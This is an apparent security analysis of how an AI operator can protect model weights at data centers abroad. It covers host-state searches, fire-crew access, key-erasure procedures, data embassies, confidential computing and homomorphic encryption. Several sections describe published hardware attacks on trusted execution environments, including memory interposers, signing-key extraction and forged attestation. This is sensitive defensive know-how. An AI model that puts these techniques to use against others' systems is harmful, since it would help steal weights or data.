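These rules concern visitors who announce themselves. American judges can also approve searches in which agents enter secretly and notify the occupier weeks later. Britain's intelligence services can enter property under a minister's warrant, and the reform that Germany's Bundestag passed in November would allow covert entry in Germany. In the UAE, the public prosecution normally authorizes searches without going to a judge, and an operator there should assume it cannot refuse anyone entry.

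### The search at Mullvad

Mullvad is a Swedish company that sells a VPN, a service that passes customers' internet traffic through its own servers so that websites cannot see where it came from. According to Mullvad, at least six national police officers came to its Gothenburg office on April 18, 2023, with a warrant, intending to seize computers that held customer data. Staff told them that no such data existed, showed them how the service worked, and argued that a seizure would be illegal. The officers consulted the prosecutor and left without taking anything.

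Mullvad asked for the records of the search, and Mullvad's *The Swedish authorities answered our protocol request* (2023) reproduces the Swedish prosecutor's reply. Germany had requested the search, and the prosecutor had approved it on February 17, two months before the visit, but would not release the records because of secrecy rules. A German prosecutor told Swedish television that the search concerned a 2021 blackmail attack on public institutions in northeastern Germany, in which an internet address had led to Mullvad. The search is thus also an example of a host acting for another state, which Mullvad learned only afterwards.

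This account comes from Mullvad, but the prosecutor's letter confirms the search and the reason for it. The legal argument was specific to Sweden, where police may search the premises of someone who is not a suspect only if there is concrete reason to expect to find evidence or something they can seize. A company that keeps no customer records can argue that no such reason exists.

An operator cannot tell officers that a site holds no model weights, because the site exists to run them. It can say that the site holds no past conversations if it deletes each one as soon as the model has answered and can show officers that it does. It can also copy Mullvad, which announced in September 2023 that all its VPN servers ran without disks, from memory that empties when the power goes off. A server for model weights can be set up to store only encrypted files and fetch the key from abroad each time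 it starts, so officers who unplug it and take it away have nothing they can read.

A server that keeps running still holds the readable weights in memory, so officers who bring specialists and leave the power on are in a much stronger position. The Swedish police came openly, listened, and phoned a prosecutor who could tell them to stop. An intelligence service that wants the weights already knows what it is looking for, so it doesn't need a legal argument about what it might find.

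### Fire crews in Moscow and the Gulf

Fires broke out at the US embassy in Moscow in August 1977 and March 1991, and both times American diplomats believed that some of the Soviet firefighters who came in were KGB officers. Smoke also blocks cameras during a fire, and people expect unfamiliar firefighters to open doors.

The most serious recent emergency at foreign-operated data centers was an attack by a third country. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones began hitting Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones hit two data centers in the UAE directly and that another landed near a third in Bahrain. It notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at such sites are there to keep out intruders. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said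 they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

AWS's first notices show how quickly an operator can lose control of its own building. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's public status page, where the company reported that the fire department had shut off power to the facility and its generators while fighting the fire. AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power. By the next morning it expected recovery to take at least a day, partly because it had to coordinate with local authorities. It later reported structural damage, and water damage from putting out the fires.

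Bahrain's Interior Ministry, which runs the police and the civil defense service, announced that civil defense teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The ministry did not name the company, and Amazon declined to discuss any specific strike. AWS wrote that it was working closely with local authorities. In these statements, neither the ministry nor Amazon said who entered the server rooms, whether AWS staff went with them, or how long the rooms were open.

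No public evidence suggests that anyone used the fires to steal data. But a host service could have taken advantage of a building without power, an operator that could not decide when to switch the power back on, and many crews whom nobody could reasonably turn away. Cameras and badge readers also fail in a power cut unless they have their own batteries.

AWS tried for six months to recover the sites. On September 15 it said it could not restore access to data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three groups of data centers that make up its UAE region. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the damage in Bahrain spread across several groups, including one disrupted in April, and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

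Even if AWS cannot restore access to the data, someone else might still be able to read a disk from the wreckage. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment, so somebody has to remove the old machines. At a site with model weights, every disk should have been encrypted from the start under a key that was never stored in the building. Staff should still count the disks as the disks leave the site and destroy them under supervision.

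### A procedure for entries that the operator cannot refuse

Military units that hold classified material plan for this in advance. STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026) lists a US Defense Department check for written instructions on protecting, removing or destroying such material in an emergency. Inspectors also check that staff can easily find the instructions, for instance beside safes and at vault exits.

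MCAS Beaufort, a Marine Corps air station in South Carolina, has published an *Emergency Action Plan (EAP)* under which staff admit fire crews to the secure areas as soon as they arrive. Nobody may risk death or injury to protect secrets from a fire. Staff collect the crews' names only once the emergency is over, then lock the vault and post two guards until someone has taken an inventory. *For Natural Or Man Made Disasters*, a US Army text on protecting encryption keys and equipment, also calls for one person on the scene to be responsible for access when uncleared crews come in, and for a report afterwards on what outsiders probably saw.

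The Marines can lock papers in a safe before they leave. A running server does not fit in a safe, so the operator has to make its contents unreadable. Adapted to a data center, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Whoever notices the emergency calls the fire service and then the duty officer abroad. People leave the danger area, and nobody stays behind to protect equipment.
2. Staff open the doors that the crew needs. They keep the other rooms shut and tell the crew's commander why, but do not obstruct a commander who has the legal power to insist.
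3. The duty officer orders the servers in the affected rooms to erase their keys. If armed people are on the grounds or the connection is failing, she does this for the whole site.
4. A member of staff goes with the crew if the commander agrees that it is safe. Cameras with their own batteries send their pictures abroad as they record.
5. Once the danger is over, staff note the crew members' names and units.
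6. Two employees guard each room that outsiders entered. If everyone has to leave the building, staff watch the entrances from a safe distance.
7. Staff count the servers, disks and network devices, compare the racks with earlier photographs, and list every machine that was out of sight at any point.
8. The machines on that list stay disconnected until inspectors have opened and checked them or the operator has replaced them. Two people abroad then have to agree before the keys return.

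The last step costs the most, and it follows American practice elsewhere. If an escort loses sight of building materials on the way to a SCIF, and staff cannot inspect them, the materials are considered compromised. An electronic device left unattended abroad can never be taken back into a SCIF. A server is harder to check than a phone and more valuable to an intruder.

Erasing keys comes early because it is fast. When armed Iranians took over the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, staff were still destroying documents, and the captors later pieced many shredded pages back together. The Beaufort plan therefore puts a box of sensitive items and the encryption material first, and supplies a sledgehammer to destroy them. Erasing a 32-byte key takes no physical effort and leaves only encrypted files behind. If a spare copy of the key stays abroad, the operator loses only some working time, so it can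 erase keys in every drill. By contrast, the Marines' plan forbids staff to erase one key-handling device during a drill.

The procedure lets one person erase the keys but requires two to restore them, because a mistaken release could lead to the loss of the weights, while a mistaken erasure wastes only hours. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve critical operations on protected models, but under the US control they build on, organizations should consider the risks of such a rule when safety requires an immediate response.

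An operator also has to protect its local staff from prosecution. In many countries it is a crime to destroy evidence once a search has begun, so an employee who types an erase command in front of police may be arrested. British police can order a person to hand over an encryption key, and refusal can bring two years in prison, or five in a national security case. Nobody on site should therefore hold a key or be able to erase one. A rule should require erasure for every unescorted entry, and someone abroad or erasure hardware should carry it out. That is easier to defend than a decision to erase keys because the visitors were police. A local lawyer should confirm this before the site opens.

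Taking all eight steps narrows an emergency crew's route to the weights and keys. A passive device that inspectors miss could still start recording once the keys are restored, as it could after a customs inspection. If the operator skips the last step and just restarts the servers, the route stays open.

### The cost of false alarms

The procedure works only if staff follow it every time, even though most alarms are false. In England, about two-fifths of the incidents fire services attend are false alarms.

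Treating every unobserved server as compromised can be expensive. Suppose a false alarm sends a crew alone into a hall with the example site's 1,000 weight servers. At two hours per server, 30 people would need a little over eight days to inspect them all. The servers cost about $300 million, and if they lose their value over four years, eight idle days waste about $1.7 million. Four false alarms a year would idle the hall for more than a month.

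If the operator instead divides the servers among ten closed rooms and the crew enters only one, a tenth as many servers wait a tenth as long, and the cost falls to about $17,000. Closed rooms also help contain a fire, so this is one of the few security measures that fire authorities are likely to welcome.

Good records reduce the work further. If cameras and rack sensors show that a rack stayed closed throughout, its servers were never out of sight and do not need to be opened. Smoke ruins this evidence, but false alarms usually involve no smoke.

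The operator can also reduce the number of fire crews that arrive. Many data centers use very sensitive smoke detectors and release water or gas only after a second detector responds. Staff on duty can check the room and report whether anything is burning. In October 2024, London's fire brigade stopped sending crews in the daytime to automatic alarms at most commercial buildings unless someone reports an actual fire. Where local rules allow this, a site staffed around the clock will have far fewer unnecessary visits.

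If a site has 400 intrusion sensors and each gives one false alarm every two years, staff will deal with 200 a year, or about four a week, and will come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Requiring two different sensors to go off before raising an alarm would remove nearly all the false alarms, but if each independently detects an intruder 90 percent of the time, both will do so only 81 percent of the time. It is better to record every alarm, check it on camera from abroad, and erase keys only when two sensors go off or the camera shows a person.

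An intelligence service could set off fire alarms on purpose, either to get a crew inside or to make staff careless. A sudden cluster of alarms is much more likely to come from dust, building work or a faulty detector, but the operator should find the cause before it lowers the detectors' sensitivity.

### Data embassies

A treaty could remove much of the host's legal right to enter a data center. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, even during a fire. The 1963 convention on consulates allows the host to assume consent if a fire or other disaster requires quick action.

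Estonia extended this protection, known as inviolability, to servers. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a "data embassy", a room in a Luxembourg government data center where Estonia keeps copies of essential state records, such as its population and land registers. Luxembourg's authorities may not search the room or seize the machines. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

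An AI company would find it hard to copy Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg. Estonia is a state, so it could sign a treaty, and it chose a fellow EU and NATO member that had little use for Estonian land records. It also keeps its main systems at home, so it can switch off the room in Luxembourg without stopping the government's work. Luxembourg still supplies the building and the power.

The Gulf "digital embassies" that CSIS describes would cover companies as well as governments. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 had several grades of protection, from data centers reserved for a foreign government to commercial services in which foreign law would cover only the customers' data. A company would get the stronger grades only if its home government signed an agreement, so an operator needs to know which grade its contract refers to before relying on the word "embassy".

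At its strongest, inviolability would legally bar search warrants, routine inspections and the lawful removal of hardware. It would also let the operator refuse a fire crew, though an operator with people in the building and $3 billion of servers would rarely want to. It cannot physically keep anyone out. In April 2024, police in Ecuador broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off relations and sued at the International Court of Justice, but the arrest had already been made. A lawsuit would do even less about stolen model weights, because a court cannot ensure that the thief deletes every copy.

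Covert access is a larger gap in the agreement's protection. Soviet intelligence recorded what typists wrote at the US embassy in Moscow while the embassy had full diplomatic protection. The agreement also does not bind third countries. Brookings, writing after the Iranian strikes, points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety, and that reinforced buildings and air defenses may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

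A treaty increases *L*, the host's loss if the operator exposes the operation. A company can complain if the host breaks a contract, but breaking a treaty creates a dispute with another government, which may have chips, arms sales or security guarantees to withhold. The treaty does not change *p*, the chance of exposure.

An agreement that makes the site inviolable should include a fire clause saying that the operator's staff may accompany emergency crews, that cameras keep running, and that nobody removes equipment. It should also guarantee residence permits for the operator's own guards and technicians, and customs clearance at the site. A host that agrees to inviolability but rejects these terms keeps most of its practical access.

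## Confidential computing against someone who holds the servers

A fire crew, a customs officer or a landlord's technician may eventually be alone with a server that holds model weights. The main commercial defense is confidential computing, which relies on a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE) that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Intel sells two versions, SGX for a single program and TDX for a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one). AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and Nvidia extends the protection to its AI chips.

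The typical confidential computing customer rents a machine and distrusts the company that owns it. An operator that owns its servers abroad worries instead that the host state's intelligence service will take control of one for ten minutes. An operator that rents servers from a local company has to worry about both.

### How encrypted weights reach a foreign server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for running a model this way. If the operator keeps its keys at home, the design works roughly as follows:

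1. Staff at headquarters encrypt the weights and give the key to a key service, a computer that releases it only under set conditions. The encrypted file goes to the site and can sit on ordinary disks.
2. A server at the site starts a TEE and loads a program that can decrypt and run a model but contains no secrets of its own.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the program.
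4. The AI chip signs a statement about itself and its firmware.
5. The key service checks that both signatures trace back to the chip makers, that the fingerprints match approved versions, and that nobody has switched on the debugging mode, which would let an outsider look inside.
6. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program that holds the private half can open it, so the host's carriers learn nothing useful.
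7. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips release the keys for that connection only after the statements pass the check.

A cloud company's built-in key service is the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the administrator's account can edit its rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could do the same, including on a government's orders. Running the key service on the operator's own machine in another country avoids this, but the operator then has to write the code that checks the statements, and a mistake in that code could expose the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring that the key originate inside a TEE and never leave it unprotected. An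 operator could come close to both meeting this requirement and keeping the key out of the cloud company's control by running the key service in a TEE at headquarters.

The key service also lets the operator see who is asking for the weights. The design includes a log of every release and a suggestion that the operator of a particularly dangerous model keep the service offline until a server needs it. If each of the example site's 1,000 weight servers restarts once a month, the service gets about 33 requests a day, so staff can check each one against the restarts they expected.

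### What the operator still has to trust

The operator no longer needs to trust the operating system, the disks or the network, but several other things can still fail:

- **The chip makers' secrets.** Every statement is only as good as the keys behind it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that a US national security letter could extract them. Those letters reach only records such as subscriber details, so the government would need a stronger order. Still, a foreign company with a site in Virginia has a host state with legal power over the chip makers too.
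- **The hardware as delivered.** Someone who altered the processor in the factory, or planted an implant in transit, may get around the protection.
- **The program inside the TEE.** It has to handle readable weights, so a backdoor in it defeats everything else. Two teams can build it separately from the same source code and compare the results.
- **The key service's rules.** A retired version of the program with a known flaw still produces a genuine statement. If the service continues to accept that version, an intruder can start it, exploit the flaw and read the weights.
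- **The mathematics of the signatures.** Intel's processors sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects is now weak. If he is right, a service that can afford the attack could forge a statement without touching a server. AMD signs with the larger P-384 curve.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will add post-quantum cryptography as it moves from SGX to TDX. Changes to later chips will not help processors already at the site, so an operator choosing servers now should ask when the models it is buying will switch to post-quantum signatures.

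### Three attacks on server memory

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules plugged into the main circuit board. The current generation of server memory is DDR5, and the previous one is DDR4. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot.

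| Attack | Team | Memory | Equipment cost | Other access required | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September) | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | DDR4 | Under €50 | Brief access to the main board, and control of the server's software | Data from memory protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap (September) | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes with the server, and control of its software | An Intel signing key, which the team used to forge SGX statements |
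| TEE.fail (October) | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik, LLC | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified operating system | Intel signing keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker could reach a server, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team built its device from second-hand electronics.

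*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, which a state service could always have paid. The lower price matters more because the attack now also takes less skill, a level that *TEE.fail* puts within reach of hobbyists. The Ritual post says the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says three. An intruder could finish in either time during a false fire alarm, but would also have to control the server's operating system.

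### Why the encrypted memory leaks

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the same shortcut in the processors' memory encryption, which uses a secret key and the data's location but nothing that changes over time. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the same ciphertext appears twice.

Suppose a program stores the answers to a series of secret yes-or-no questions, one after another, at the same memory location. An observer on the memory connection sees only two ciphertexts, repeating. Once the observer knows one answer, they can read all the others without breaking the cipher. Cryptographic code handles many such small values while signing, so the observer can gradually work out the signing key.

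Model weights are a poor target for this method. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which might hold 16 weights, and there are far too many possible combinations to match against known ciphertexts. Signing keys are a much better target, because the key service will release the weights' decryption key to anyone who can sign a convincing statement.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness by varying the encryption with every write and detecting old data. But tracking every write takes memory and time, and that version could protect only 512 megabytes. Server versions had to cover up to a terabyte, so Intel dropped both safeguards. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update to processors already sold can restore them.

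### A genuine Nvidia statement from another machine

TEE.fail also defeated the check on Nvidia's chips without breaking into one. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a TEE in the server's main processor, and the key service checks one statement from the processor and one from the Nvidia chip. The team forged the processor's statement with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own. Their machine passed Nvidia's attestation while running its work without protection.

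If an operator's key service accepts any genuine chip, a host-state intelligence agency could obtain the weights without entering the data center. It could buy a server of the same model, extract the server's signing key in its own laboratory, and use the key to request the weights. The release log would show this only as one more request.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related flaw in how clients connect to TEEs. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, an attacker silently redirected a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI features in WhatsApp, among others. In both cases, the attestation established what software a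 machine was running but not where the machine was.

The remedy is a list of the operator's own chips. The chip maker's certificate ties each processor's signing key to a unique identifier. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai 2026) proposes that an organization sign a certificate for every processor it manages, and that the key service refuse any processor without one. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Intel offers a similar feature for its own processors. The example site would need about 2,000 entries if each weight server has two processors. Staff could record the identifiers before the servers leave the factory.

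With such a list, a signing key from a laboratory's own server is useless. The service has to extract one from a listed processor, which means reaching a machine at the site. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can do that, because the organization is responsible for its own physical security. So the list protects a foreign site against outsiders with their own machines, but protection from people inside the building still depends on guards, cameras and inspections.

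### The dispute over physical access

Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers attacks with such devices out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no update. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an additional memory encryption feature on some processors. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could repair the flaw, and published everything needed to build the device.

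Researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing because they do not trust the host. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers design server TEEs for data centers whose operator provides the physical security, while many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting that operator. Schneier on Security responds similarly to the physical-access objection, saying that secure enclaves are meant to guard against the person who has the machine.

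The chip makers have a good argument for customers of a large cloud company at home, but a much weaker one for operators abroad. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and considers it a mistake to exclude the host from what a customer trusts. In her view, the technology makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customer data, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. That deterrent doesn't apply to an intelligence service that sends an officer in with the fire crew, because the service has no cloud business to lose.

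The industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, wants to ensure that reading a TEE's data is not "an economically or logically viable attack". Current chips may achieve this against a thief who hopes to take a few thousand dollars from a bank account. But if the weights are worth $1 billion to the host, the price of a $1,000 device will not deter it, and the only real deterrent is the risk of being caught in the building. RAND asks that TEEs protecting the most dangerous models resist physical attack, and processors whose makers exclude such attacks from their threat models cannot meet that requirement on their own.

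### New attacks in 2026

In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that works at the full speed of DDR5 memory and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which a defender could notice.

DDRop makes some of the processor's writes disappear rather than trying to read data. The processor later reads old data and takes it for new. The team compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, in which an old entry still reads perfectly and nothing shows that a newer one is missing. On Intel TDX, the team used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and to forge attestation statements. On AMD servers, the attack could interfere with protected virtual machines. The attacker again needs control of the server's software, according to The Hacker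 News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Encryption that never produces the same ciphertext twice would stop TEE.fail's dictionary method, but stopping DDRop also requires a way for the processor to check whether data is current. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Two other attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026), also from September, lets somebody who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs a machine's virtual machines, read and change memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP or forge a valid statement. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that software alone could extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD designed the signing keys to change with each firmware update, so that a flaw in old firmware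 would not discredit new firmware. But anyone who has the root secret can calculate the keys for every version, including later ones, so updating a compromised processor does not make its statements trustworthy again.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January and the second in April. They tested one Milan model, and their result does not carry over to newer generations, but an operator has no reason to take the risk and should refuse Milan servers for any work that depends on attestation. It should also ask AMD which newer processors and firmware versions Mior affects.

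### Weights in the AI chip's memory

The weights spend most of their time in the AI chip's own memory, which is stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security study of Nvidia's H100, confirms that this memory has to hold the weights in plaintext while the chip uses them. It also finds that Nvidia publishes too little for outsiders to judge how well the protection holds.

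Nvidia's protection has grown with each generation:

| Generation | What confidential mode encrypts in transit | Memory on the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Transfers between main processor and AI chip | Access control, no encryption |
| Blackwell | The same, and the NVLink connections between AI chips | Sources disagree about encryption |
| Rubin | Every connection in a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors | Nvidia says it protects the memory |

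Published sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt their memory, which matters to an operator because many of the servers it could buy today are Blackwell systems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that Blackwell does, but its tests did not include a Blackwell system in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that both Hopper and Blackwell only control who may read the memory and leave the weights there in plaintext. It cites the H100 study, which did not examine Blackwell. The 2026 Blackwell benchmark describes the weights as protected while they are in the chip's memory, which would be true whether the chip encrypts the memory or only controls access to it. The operator should ask Nvidia for a written answer and, until it has one, plan as if the weights are in plaintext.

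Plaintext in HBM is harder to reach than data in ordinary memory modules. The stacks sit inside the chip's package, so there is no slot for an interposer, and someone with a screwdriver and ten minutes of access cannot tap them as the 2025 teams tapped memory modules. A laboratory might be able to tap them if it can open the package while keeping the chip working. Attackers also have methods that don't require opening the package. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work in which modified driver software copied the contents of an AI chip's memory over the PCIe link, which connects the chip to the rest of the server, while the chip continued to serve users.

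For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain spanning the whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) adds that every connection carries encrypted data. The example site's model fits in the memory of eight chips, so all of it could stay within one rack, and nobody could read the weights from a cable between chips. Before buying, the operator should ask whether the main processors' memory encryption produces the same ciphertext when the same data is written again, and whether it detects old data substituted for current data, since the attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on those two gaps.

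Confidential mode also reduces performance. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 percent and write that most models run without confidential mode for that reason. NVIDIA claims up to 98 percent of normal performance. If throughput fell by 10 to 20 percent, the example site would need 111 to 250 more servers, costing $33 million to $75 million. At NVIDIA's figure, it would need about 20 more, costing $6 million. Because these estimates differ so much, an operator should measure the loss with its own model before deciding whether to use confidential mode.

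### Scrambling the weights with CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, assumes that an attacker will get a raw copy of the chip's memory. Ordinary AI software stores weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order of the model's layers, so an attacker can turn even a raw copy back into a working model. CloakLM tries to make the copy useless by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can move again later. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

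The team tested models with 8 to 30 billion weights on Nvidia's L40S, a smaller data-center card that does not use HBM. CloakLM cut the share of memory stored in unbroken stretches from over 90 percent to under 3 percent. In about eight hours, the team rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. In a second experiment, which imitated a tap on the PCIe link in software, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of a small stolen classifier from about 90 percent to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

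The slowdown was small. Moving the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per chip and did not slow answers as long as the software did it at most once every 1,000 or so steps of the model. Filling the link slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, the example site's 1-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to load. In return, copying 48 gigabytes out of the chip took over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. At the same rates over one link, copying a terabyte would take nearly three hours instead of 16 minutes.

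CloakLM treats the server's operating system, drivers and firmware as trusted, and the surrounding hardware and neighboring machines as untrusted. These assumptions fit unusually well for an operator that owns its site and runs its own software in a country whose officials may touch its hardware. CloakLM fails if the intruder controls the server's software, because that software has to keep track of where every piece is. It can also run together with confidential computing.

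The weights remain in plaintext, however, and the test showed only that one method of reassembly failed within eight hours. A terabyte contains about 500,000 pieces, far too many to try in every order. A laboratory would more likely look for pieces whose numbers have similar patterns. If the model is a modified version of a public one, the laboratory could match each piece against the original. Jain and colleagues did not test these methods. They aim to make theft harder, and accept that somebody with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to justify adding it to a site, but an operator should not treat scrambled weights as encrypted ones.

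### Software access, minutes at the rack, and a captured server

The value of all this to the operator depends on how much of the server the host's service controls, and for how long.

Confidential computing is designed to protect against a service that has only software access, through a hacked administrator account or a landlord's hypervisor. Without it, the intruder could copy the weights from memory. The software-only attacks of 2026 show that this protection sometimes fails, and a top-tier service may know of unpublished flaws. Current processors, prompt updates and a key service that rejects old versions therefore reduce the risk to the weights, encryption keys and user data but do not eliminate it.

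An intelligence service with minutes of physical access, for instance during a fire alarm, has enough time to install a device. Most servers must be shut down to change a memory module, so installing the device erases the key from memory. The server then has to request the key from the key service again, and the operator can refuse. The inspection after any unobserved visit should include replacing the memory modules, since an intelligence service could build its device into one that looks normal.

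Removing the device is not enough if it has already been used to steal a signing key, because the key remains valid. The operator should therefore take the exposed processors off its list of approved processors and either replace them or, on Intel servers, reset the identity that the list refers to, which invalidates the machine's old certificates. These steps make the weights harder to reach, but an intruder could still get to them if the key service accepts any genuine chip or if staff restart the servers without inspecting them.

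The worst case is that the service takes a server to a laboratory, and chip makers promise no protection against this. If the service keeps the server powered on the way, specialists have unlimited time to try to extract the weights from the AI chip's memory. Nobody has publicly shown that this would work against current chips, but an operator should assume it could. Protecting the weights would then require enclosures that erase secrets when opened, or methods that compute on encrypted data.

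If the server lost power during the theft, the laboratory has an encrypted disk and a processor whose signing key it can probably extract. It still needs the key service to send the disk key. Suppose driving to the laboratory takes an hour and extracting the signing key takes 15 minutes. The operator then has about 75 minutes to notice that the server is missing and remove it from the list of servers allowed to receive keys. A daily inventory would be far too slow, but if each server reported to headquarters every minute, the operator would notice almost immediately. The key service should also accept requests only over the site's own encrypted links, so that the thief needs a working encryptor as well as the server.

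## Other ways to keep weights from whoever holds the machines

Confidential computing leaves readable weights inside the AI chip, so an attacker with a laboratory who captures a running server may eventually extract them. An operator has four other options: computing on weights that stay encrypted, sealing the hardware in an enclosure that erases its secrets when opened, keeping part of the model in another country, or holding the keys abroad and withdrawing them when something goes wrong.

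### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the operator picks a secret number, 1,009. It encrypts a weight of 3 by adding a random multiple of the secret, say 52 × 1,009, which gives 52,471. It encrypts an input of 5 with 17 × 1,009, which gives 17,158. A server abroad multiplies the two encrypted numbers and returns 900,297,418. The operator divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 15, which is 3 × 5. If the server adds the encrypted numbers instead, it gets 69,629, and the remainder is 8, or 3 + 5. The weight, the input and the answer are never unencrypted on the server.

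Anyone who knows a few of the original numbers can easily work out the toy scheme's secret. Real schemes also add a small random error to every encrypted number. The errors grow with each multiplication, so the server regularly has to run a slow refresh step called bootstrapping. Real schemes cannot divide or compare numbers directly. A language model needs both, so the server has to approximate them with long chains of additions and multiplications.

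A server can hold encrypted weights or receive encrypted questions, as *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains. Most of the fast systems encrypt only the question, and the server holds readable weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that they do not protect the server's weights. An operator abroad needs the weights encrypted, which takes more computation because nearly every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers instead of one. Its system would therefore run slower than the published speeds suggest.

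Even so, they are very slow. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU for Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that one Nvidia A100 chip ran an ordinary Llama model with 13 billion weights for 512 tokens in about 10 seconds, or 0.02 seconds per token, which is about 5,000 times as fast even though the model is larger.

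A model has to process the whole question before it writes its first token. For a question of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, this took Fan and colleagues 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100. In November, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, did this step in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. *CryptoTensors* (2025) had called the method impractical because a model with about 100 million weights needed several minutes for one pass. A year later, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a model of about that size, in under 5 seconds on eight H100s.

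Memory is a further obstacle. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes when encoded for homomorphic computation, against about 16 gigabytes normally. They compressed this about a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in how the server encodes readable weights. Encrypted weights are supposed to look random, so this compression probably would not work on them. The example site's model has about 125 times as many weights, so if memory and time rise in proportion, it would need 14 petabytes of memory and more than three hours per token on one chip.

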